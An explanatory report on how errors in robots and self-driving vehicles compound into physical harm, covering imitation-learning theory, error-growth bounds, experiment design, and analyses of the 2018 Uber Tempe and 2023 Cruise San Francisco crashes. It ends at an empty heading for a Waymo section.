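# Testing whether errors in robots and self-driving vehicles compound into physical harm

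## What it means for a robot's errors to compound

Embodied AI is software that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, humanoid robot, delivery robot or self-driving car. The machine completes a task through many small actions, and each action starts from wherever the previous one left the machine and its surroundings. If a robot grips an object crookedly, the grip is still crooked when the robot lifts the object and carries it across the room. Engineers say that errors compound when early ones make later ones more likely, larger or more dangerous. Experiments can test whether this happens and whether it leads to injury or damage, but "compounding" covers several processes, and a test for one may miss the others.

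The practical concern is physical harm, which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) count among the risks of embodied AI in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*. They argue that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover all of those risks. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then began to pull over when the car should have stayed still.

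### How the software is built

That taxi had a modular design, in which a perception module uses sensor readings to estimate what is where, a planning module picks a route or a series of movements, and a control module turns the plan into motor commands. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers first put machine learning into individual modules and then, from the 2010s, trained policies that go straight from sensor input to action. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns observations into actions.

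The best-known policies of this sort are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) writes such a policy as π(a_t:t+H | h_t, l). The network takes the instruction l and the history h of observations and actions up to time t, and produces a sequence of actions a starting at time t, with a length that depends on H.

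Some developers add a planner to a VLA. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" VLAs, where one model does everything, with hierarchical ones, where a vision-language model breaks the job into parts and directs lower-level VLAs. The idea is older than VLAs. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces it to SayCan, in which a language model proposed actions from a fixed set of robot skills, and to Inner Monologue, which fed reports of success and descriptions of the scene back to the language model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) advises builders to start with a single model and add a hierarchy when they need readable subtasks, live corrections from a user or a long memory.

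The design affects what an experimenter can observe. In a modular system, perception passes a wrong position estimate to planning as a number that an engineer can log. A flat VLA has no such handover, so an engineer can readily log only its input images and output actions. Both designs form a feedback loop with the world, because each action changes the scene that the next camera image shows.

An episode is one attempt at a whole task. A stage is a change in the world that the task requires, and a step is a single control action. In a four-stage task from *HEX* (2026), a humanoid robot squats and grasps a box, turns toward a table, moves to the table and stops, then squats again to put the box down. The robot completed all four stages in eight of fifteen episodes (53.3%). A stage can take hundreds of steps. CALVIN, a widely used simulated test, gives a robot arm five instructions in a row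 and allows up to 360 steps for each.

Most VLAs choose those steps in action chunks, short sequences of actions that the policy commits to before it processes another image. One policy tested in *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) predicts 30 actions at a time and executes 20 of them before it processes another image, so any error in between goes uncorrected until then. But short chunks make the motion less consistent. In *GaussVLA* (2026), the average number of CALVIN instructions completed rose from 1.47 to 1.65 when the chunk grew from 10 to 20 actions, and fell to 1.32 at 50.

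### From fault to harm

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies how computer systems break down, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the point at which the system no longer does what it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and stresses that many errors never do. The system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it first, or a redundant component may compensate for it. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault for any component that relies on it, and the sequence starts again in that component.

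Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, which is close to the wording in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies. Definitions of "hazard" vary more. The guide defines it as a "potential source of harm", which makes a kettle of boiling water a hazard wherever it stands. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The second definition is more useful for an experiment because a log can record when the system enters a state that can lead to injury or damage. Leveson and Thomas also warn against treating hazards as a kind of component failure. An aircraft in perfect working order can still fly into a mountainside, and a test that records only failures will miss that kind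 of hazard.

Suppose a household robot is fetching a mug of hot tea for someone at a table. A knock has shifted its camera mount (the fault), so its estimate of the mug's position is off by two centimetres (the error). The gripper closes on the rim and the mug tips (the failure). The robot keeps going and moves the tilted mug over the person's hand (the hazard). Tea spills and scalds the hand (the harm).

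Every link in this chain can break:

- A calibration check at start-up may detect the shifted camera before the robot relies on it.
- If the shift goes unnoticed, a fresh image from a camera on the wrist may correct the estimate before the gripper closes. That is recovery, a return from an error or failure state to one from which the robot can complete the task safely.
- A lid on the mug is a physical limit, and it keeps the tea in even when the mug tips.
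- The person may see the mug coming and pull the hand away.

Safeguards can also fail together. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical mobile robot, also with a shifted camera, whose planner leaves too little room beside an obstacle. As the robot turns, the obstacle drops out of view, so the camera no longer captures images that could correct the estimate. If the collision monitor relies on the same estimate, it approves the same bad path. A proximity sensor on a separate mount could still trigger a stop if it covers the right area and the robot can brake in the distance left.

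### Four meanings of compounding

Authors write of "compounding", "cascading" and "accumulating" errors almost interchangeably. At least four different things can be going on.

The simplest form of compounding is *accumulation*, in which errors don't affect one another but more steps give more chances to fail. A robot unloading a dishwasher may have the same small chance of dropping and breaking each plate, whatever happened to the plate before. It is still more likely to break at least one plate in a load of twenty than in a load of five.

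*Dependence* means that one error raises the chance of later errors. *JARVIS* (2026) points out that in brick assembly, for example, each placement changes the scene and constrains the actions after it. A misplaced brick may leave the next one with nothing to sit on.

*Amplification* means that a deviation grows from step to step. Suppose a wheel slips and leaves a delivery robot pointing one degree off course. The robot will be about 17 centimetres from its path after ten metres and about 35 after twenty, even if it makes no further mistakes. Correcting the heading stops the deviation from growing.

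In *escalation*, the consequences of successive errors become more severe. For example, a kitchen robot knocks a glass off the counter and breaks it, then drives through the shards and spreads them to where a child is playing barefoot. The second error need not be geometrically larger than the first, and the first need not make it more likely.

One episode can contain all four, but the dishwasher example shows that the first can occur alone. Ma and colleagues argue that small errors grow as they pass between perception, decision and action, and that actions that are each safe locally can be unsafe together. These claims describe how errors can compound, but not how often this happens in a given machine.

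### Why a success rate cannot tell them apart

Robots do worse on longer tasks, and researchers often attribute this to compounding. In real-robot trials reported in *PACE* (2026), one policy succeeded in 90.0% of attempts at two-stage tasks and 43.3% of attempts at four-stage tasks. Accumulation alone would cause some drop, since the success rate for two unconnected two-stage tasks in a row would be 81%. The measured rate was much lower, but the four-stage tasks were different tasks and may have had harder stages. Dependence would also lower the rate, as would an offset that grew until the gripper missed. The success rate doesn't measure escalation, because a robot that stops short of the table and a robot that drops its load on someone's foot both score zero.

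Long tasks also cause other kinds of failure. *PACE* sorts failures on a block-routing task into wrong stage, wrong colour and wrong grasp. Wrong-stage failures can happen even when the robot has made no earlier mistake, because it passes through the same region several times, the images look alike, and the policy carries out behaviour from another stage.

The way a test is scored can also make errors appear to compound. A CALVIN episode ends at the first instruction the robot fails, so the share of episodes that reach the fifth instruction can never exceed the share that reach the fourth. *CounterAlign* (2026) calls a decline on CALVIN "a natural consequence of error accumulation". That description is fair if it means only that the robot has more chances to fail, but the decline is not evidence that one error led to another.

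The timing of failures is better evidence of compounding than a bare success rate. It can be used to estimate the failure rate per step, which is the chance of failing at a step given no failure before it. If that rate were constant, there would be fewer failures toward the end of an episode, because fewer attempts would still be running. *AnyUser* (2026) found that a household robot's failures on long routes instead increased, with 17.3% in the first third of the route, 24.6% in the middle third and 58.1% in the last. *AnyUser* interprets this as a sign that small position errors build up, but also reports that the problem is worst where the route runs through hidden areas or under furniture. If such places tend to come late in the route, the failure rate would rise even if earlier errors had no effect.

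Robot policies often do better when they execute several actions between observations, and one proposed reason is that this limits compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this explanation by varying the amount of training data, since more data should cover more of the states a policy reaches through its own mistakes. Compounding errors played a significant part only with the smallest training set, which had 100 demonstrations.

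A more direct method is to introduce an error at a chosen moment and compare matched runs, which are identical up to that moment and differ afterwards in one respect. A null control, which follows the same procedure but changes nothing, measures the noise. Pakdamansavoji used this method in simulation with ten policies, but most of the changes were to the world, such as a shifted camera or a moved block, and only a few were to the robot. Of 293 null controls, 290 gave the same result on every instruction, so the noise was small.

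Where the policy completed the affected instruction in every version of the run, it went on to complete the next one 85.5% of the time with no change, 78.0% when the change was present from the start of the affected instruction, and 77.5% when it arrived mid-motion. The drop may come from the displaced camera rather than from an error spreading from one stage to the next. A camera that moved during one instruction is still out of place during the next, so a policy that copes badly with the displacement is affected in both. Pakdamansavoji favours that explanation, but notes that the runs also ended the affected instruction in different states, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of those states from the effect of the camera.

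### What differs from a software agent

Software agents, AI programs that act by editing files or using websites, also work in many steps and make early errors, but they or their users can often restore a saved copy and try again. A robot that fails to put a cup on a shelf begins its next attempt with the cup wherever it fell. Exact restoration is difficult even in simulation. Restoring a saved state in CALVIN can shift objects by up to a centimetre, so Pakdamansavoji replayed every run from its first action. With a physical robot, the experimenter has to rebuild the scene by hand, so two starts meant to be identical are only approximately the same.

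A robot's surroundings can also change while its software computes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that checks a corridor, finds it clear, and sets off after a person has stepped in. The observation was correct when the robot made it, but relying on it became dangerous even though no component failed. The same problem occurs in ordinary software when a shared file changes between being checked and being used, but a moving robot also needs distance to stop. Waiting is not always safe either, because a car that stops in a traffic lane while its software computes its next move creates a new hazard.

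Recovery and harm need separate records because some changes cannot be undone. A robot that drops a glass may sweep up the pieces, fetch another and finish laying the table. The log will show a successful episode even though the robot broke a glass.

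## Why errors might grow, and what theory predicts

Engineers train most VLAs by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a training algorithm fits a policy that reproduces the person's action for each recorded observation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each pair of observation and action as a separate example, much as a photo classifier learns from separate photos. Unlike a classifier's errors, however, a robot's errors change which images it receives next.

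A policy trained on demonstrations may reach situations they don't cover. For example, if a skilled operator always drives a delivery robot down the middle of the corridor, the recordings will contain almost no images taken ten centimetres from the wall. If the robot drifts that close under the policy's control, the policy's input will be unlike its training data, and it will be more likely to steer wrongly again and drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy trained on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle because no example showed how to get out. Adding more of the expert's play did not help.

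### How fast mistakes can multiply

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a ceiling on the cost of such mistakes. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, in situations that the expert gets into. The ceiling then follows from a short argument:

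1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still in a situation that the expert gets into, so ε describes its error rate.
2. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After the first mistake, the policy may be in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and ε no longer applies. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
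4. A chance of at most Tε of losing at most T gives an expected extra cost of at most T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the ceiling is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the ceiling to 40 but the expected loss without compounding only to 0.2.

Many tasks will stay well below the ceiling, but some come close. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence, basing each prediction on the one before. One wrong prediction makes the later ones wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same ε, the formula for this example gives 4.7 wrong predictions over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

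The T² comes from the assumption that the first mistake ruins the rest of the episode. That is realistic for a humanoid that falls over and far too gloomy for an arm that can reach again. (A model with clean, contaminated and failed states, which an engineer can fit to run logs, drops the assumption and lets the robot return from contaminated to clean.)

### What recovery changes

Ross and colleagues replaced that assumption with a quantity they call u, the most that one mistake can add to the total cost of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now stands for the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the expected extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. But an expert can't undo a mistake such as knocking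 a glass off a counter, and if the broken glass spoils every later step, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again.

Their training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims to lower ε in the situations the policy's own actions lead to. The algorithm first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then performs the task, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats.

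One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. When policies were trained only on a human expert's laps, adding more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds of training, whereas after 15 rounds DAgger produced a policy that never fell.

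When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. A real car trained with DAgger would have to drive with a half-trained policy, so the method is hard to use where mistakes cause damage.

These bounds also give little information about harm. Suppose the expert never injures anyone and we count only whether an injury occurs. The chance of an injury is then at most Tε, which is also the upper limit on the chance of making any mistake at all. The bounds don't give the share of mistakes that lead to an injury, so an experiment has to measure it.

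### How feedback changes the size of an error

The bounds so far treat each action as right or wrong, but a robot's errors also have a size. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, and x(t) is its distance from the centre line after t steps. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by a number a and adds a new error of 1 mm:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 1 mm

The number a depends on both the machine's physics and the policy's reaction. If the robot steers back toward the line, a is below 1. If it ignores the deviation, a is 1, and if it steers further away, a is above 1. For a robot that starts on the line, the deviation after 50 steps is (a⁵⁰ − 1)/(a − 1) mm, or 50 mm when a is 1.

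| a | Deviation after 50 steps | What is left of the first 1 mm error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 1,164 mm | 107 mm |
| 1 | 50 mm | 1 mm |
| 0.9 | about 10 mm | 0.006 mm |

After the same error is repeated 50 times, one robot hits the wall while another is still within a centimetre of its line. With a = 0.9, the robot stays within 10 mm of its line however long the corridor is, because at 10 mm each step's correction cancels the new error. In this example, all the errors point the same way, as they might with a bent camera mount. If the errors fall randomly to the left or right, they partly cancel, and the typical deviation drops to about 256, 7 and 2 mm in the three cases.

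On a real robot, a is unlikely to be the same everywhere. A policy may steer well within a few centimetres of the demonstrated path, where it has many training examples, and badly beyond that. Small errors would then die out while larger ones grew, and a test that introduced only small errors would not detect the growth.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

With a = 1.1, the deviation grows exponentially, which is much faster than T². Ross and Bagnell's bound does not rule this out for robots, because it counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. If the expert moves the gripper 10 mm and the policy moves it 10.001 mm, that counts as a mistake even though the policy has copied the expert almost perfectly. With continuous movements, nearly every action is a mistake in this sense, so ε is about 1 and T²ε is far larger than the worst possible cost.

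Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that imitation can cause errors to grow exponentially even on machines that seem easy to control. The machines in their main result are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the machine is left alone and when the expert controls it. But for at least one task in the family they constructed, the error in execution over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error that an algorithm can achieve on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 after 50 steps, 132 after 100 and more than 17,000 after 200.

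The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would make the other unstable. The machines differ only in how they respond to errors in one direction, say sideways. Neither expert ever strays sideways, so both sets of demonstrations look the same and can't be used to identify the machine. Whatever sideways reaction the trained policy has, sideways errors grow on at least one of the two machines. This is true even if it has no sideways reaction, because on one machine the reactions it copied from the expert cancel a natural coupling that had kept sideways errors small. In the simplest version of the proof, sideways errors grow by a factor of at least 1 + μ/4 per step, where μ is a parameter of the construction that can be as high as 0.5. When μ is 0.4, this factor is 1.1, as in the corridor example.

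The result rests on several assumptions:

- The algorithm has only the demonstrations. It cannot practise on the machine or ask the expert for more.
- The algorithm has no model of how the machine responds. With one, it could consider only policies that keep the machine stable.
- The demonstrations keep to a narrow set of states. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth when the expert keeps the machine stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough.
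- The learned policy reacts smoothly, and to the current state only. If its actions are partly random, the randomness is the same in every state.

If the machine may be unstable when left alone, as a two-legged humanoid is, the restriction on the policy no longer applies, and the error can grow as fast as 2^T for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations.

Both results are about the worst case, so they show that such tasks exist but not that pouring tea is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the task they had built for their proof and found that behaviour cloning got worse at it during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. An engineer who checked only that error would have thought training was going well. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the machine was stable by itself.

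### Conditions that keep errors small

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that when actions are discrete, such as the moves in a board game, a longer task need not make imitation worse in some settings, provided that the algorithm minimises the log loss. This standard penalty in language-model training is large when the model gives a low probability to the expert's choice. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the result requires the policy to match the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible for words or chess moves but not for deterministic continuous movements. Some VLAs make each movement discrete by dividing it into small bins, but this leaves a rounding error at each step, and rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

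Action chunks can also keep errors from compounding. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that with long enough chunks, the error in execution stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof assumes that the machine is stable when left alone, and that the predicted actions would keep some model of the machine stable, though the model need not be accurate. While the machine executes a chunk, the flawed policy can't react to a deviation, and the machine's own stability shrinks it. Suppose the policy's reaction at the start of each chunk triples a deviation, and every step then reduces it by 10%. Chunks of 11 steps are enough to make it shrink overall. If the policy multiplied the deviation by 30 instead, 33 steps would be enough,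 so the required length rises slowly.

A robot arm can meet the stability condition if the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to each one. Zhang and colleagues simulated such an arm hanging up a tool and found that success rose sharply when it executed somewhat longer chunks of actions between observations. Predicting many actions but executing only one before the next observation did not give the same benefit. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

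But a position controller steadies only the gripper. If a mug in the gripper starts to slip, it keeps slipping while the robot finishes the current chunk of actions, so a longer chunk delays any attempt at recovery. The results of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggest that the stabilising effect may also matter less with more training data.

For machines that are unstable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrations. While the expert controls the machine, software adds small random errors to the actions before the machine carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the data include these corrections. If half the demonstrations have this noise and half do not, the squared error in execution grows at most in proportion to T. Recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic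 in HalfCheetah. A policy trained on the intended actions did about as well as one trained with DAgger, without a half-trained policy ever having to control the machine.

This guarantee requires that the expert keeps the machine stable, and that both the machine and the expert respond smoothly. Contact is a problem for smoothness because the force on a gripper jumps when it touches a table. Zhang and colleagues also note that random noise may be undesirable in very dexterous work. Such noise would be dangerous in a demonstration where a robot hands someone a knife.

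### Errors in a language model's own history

Some robots use a language model as a planner and give it a text record of the episode so far. Wrong entries in that record could lead to more wrong entries even if nothing in the world has changed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

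Accuracy per turn fell anyway as the task went on. Qwen3-32B did best in this part of the study and was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused the decline. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the lower the accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. This is good evidence that later errors depend on earlier ones, since the experimenters controlled the errors and kept the length of the history the same.

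Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers, or because the history leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, but the experiment did not establish which of these mattered. For models without this mode, instructions to check earlier answers did not reliably reduce the effect, and showing the model only the most recent turns worked better.

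A planner that reads its own log could be vulnerable in the same way. If it has recorded "the cup is in the sink" when the cup is on the floor, that entry could mislead it about the cup, and several such entries could also make its next plan less accurate in unrelated ways. But a robot's planner may also receive new camera images that show the log is wrong, whereas the models in the experiment had no independent check on their totals. The finding does not apply to a flat VLA that works from the current image alone, because it has no record of its earlier outputs.

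Sinha and colleagues also looked at failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks for language models, and estimated that 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence because they searched annotated failures for signs that a model had repeated or built on its earlier mistakes, but did not check how often successful runs showed the same signs. The models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so a planner built on a 2026 model needs its own test, which is cheap because it requires no robot.

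### Predictions that an experiment can check

If errors accumulate without making later errors more likely, and every step is equally hard, each step succeeds with the same probability p, and an episode of T steps succeeds with probability p^T. At p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below half after 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after 693. If errors do make later errors more likely, the failure rate per step should rise over the episode.

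If errors amplify, a small push in one of two matched runs should make the runs move further apart over time. An experimenter can test this by pushing the gripper 5 mm off course in one run, then recording the distance between the gripper's positions in the two runs at every later step. If that distance is multiplied by a at each step, after ten steps it will be about 13 mm when a is 1.1 and less than 2 mm when a is 0.9. Repeating the test with larger pushes would show whether the policy corrects small deviations but magnifies large ones.

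If errors grow because the training data has gaps, adding demonstrations of flawless performance should do little for a robot that is already off course, while adding the same number of demonstrations of recovering from mistakes should help a lot. If both kinds help equally, the gaps are probably not the main cause.

The theory of action chunking predicts that executing longer chunks should reduce the growth of gripper errors on a position-controlled arm but increase the growth of errors on a robot that needs constant feedback to stay upright. On the arm, the number of actions the policy predicts but never executes should make little difference.

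An experimenter can test a planner by putting false entries in its log and leaving the scene untouched, or by disturbing the scene and keeping the log accurate. If false entries alone make later plans worse, including plans that don't involve the objects in those entries, the planner is self-conditioning. If plans get worse only when the scene is disturbed, the errors are spreading through the physical world.

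## Finding chains worth testing in accident investigations

To check any of these predictions, an experimenter first has to choose a particular chain of errors. Accident investigations are a good source, because investigators have already traced how a real chain ended in harm. Turning their findings into a test takes four steps:

1. Write a timeline of what the machine sensed, computed and did, from its logs where possible.
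2. Mark the links, the points where one event or wrong state led to the next.
3. For each link, ask what would have happened if it had been different and everything before it had been the same.
4. Choose a link to vary. The experimenter has to be able to change it without changing anything else, and to measure the effect without hurting anyone.

Two self-driving crashes have public records detailed enough to work through in this way.

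### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself with software that Uber was developing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table condenses the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

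| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
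| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way; software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Most of the wrong predictions follow from two rules in the software. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. The woman was walking across the road, but after most label changes the software treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

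The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before.

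The wrong labels led to wrong predictions, which did not trigger the planner to brake. This is dependence between modules, but the timeline does not establish that one wrong label made the next more likely, since the woman may have been hard to classify throughout. The software's errors also did not cause the operator's inattention. The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. The NTSB attributes this to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

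Several tests and calculations help show what would have happened if one link had been different. Volvo simulated the approach with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course, where it either avoided a moving dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

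Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Both the label and the prediction had improved, so the replay can't show which improvement mattered.

Removing the one-second delay alone might have made little difference. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the software would have needed more than a second to reach its maximum permitted braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that without the delay, the impact speed would have been 31 to 35 mph instead of 39, or about 22 mph if the car had also used the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash. An experiment that varied only the delay could therefore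 miss most of its effect.

An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late, because the operator had taken three seconds to take control after a routine alert, nineteen minutes earlier, that the software was disengaging.

The discarded motion history is a better link to start with because it comes early in the chain and first affects a predicted path, which an engineer can measure without a collision. The engineer could run two versions of the software on the same recorded sensor data and the same sequence of labels. One version would keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the other would drop them. The engineer would then compare how soon each version predicts that the woman will enter the car's lane. Once either version brakes, the recording no longer matches what the car would sense, so the rest of the test needs a simulator.

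But keeping the history might not be enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some motion history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. The experimenter should therefore vary the lane assumption as well as the history, which gives four versions to compare. The experimenter could also force the label to change at chosen moments, a form of fault injection, to find out how many changes it takes to delay the brakes.

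### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which dragged her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the crash. It filed the redacted analysis with a California regulator, together with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024).

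The Nissan was travelling at 21.7 mph when it hit the woman, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The robotaxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before hitting her, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

The software then had to determine which side of the car had been hit. It relied on lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and they detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, rather than make an emergency stop as it would have after a frontal one. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

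The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, but for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. The software never recognised that she was there. It stopped the car because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it registered as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to its final stop three seconds later.

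This is a clear case of escalation, because the vehicle's response to one collision further endangered the person it had just hit. It is less clear how much injury the dragging added. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" such injury.

Early accounts of a crash can leave out the most important link in the chain. Cruise's first video ended before the car dragged the woman, and on the night of the crash its staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. In the Uber case, the operator told investigators she had been using the car's built-in tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no such activity.

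Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman entirely if it had sent a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her. It also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the braking deadline, and software that responded within that time could have stopped the car. Koopman (2024), who analysed the same documents, also argues that the car could have stopped much sooner. Exponent's point that a human driver would probably have hit her too is relevant to blame, but doesn't settle whether a faster reaction would have broken the chain.

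The dragging itself seems to have required two errors, the misread impact and the mislabelled map:

| | Map correct | Map wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact read as frontal** | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |
| **Impact read as side** | Car probably stays where it is | Car pulls over and drags her |

Exponent calls the misread impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but if its account is right, correcting either one would have kept the car still. Only the bottom right-hand case happened, so the other three are predictions that an experimenter could check in simulation or with a dummy on a closed track.

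The software's label for the woman was intermittent, as in the Uber crash, but Exponent ruled this out as a factor in the dragging. The collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a more stable label would not have changed its response. The software also lost track of her before the impact, and a more accurate estimate of her position could have changed the response.

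The car's traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion, but the car kept driving. An experimenter could also compare the existing software with a version that stops the car when traction control activates soon after a collision, and measure how much this shortens the dragging.

According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise issued a recall in November 2023 because its cars could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed where they were. By this account, the defect was in the car's response rather than in its misreading of the impact. A car that always stays put after a collision doesn't need to know which side was hit, but it may block traffic or an ambulance, so a test should measure those effects too.

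### Waymo in a power cut, December 2025

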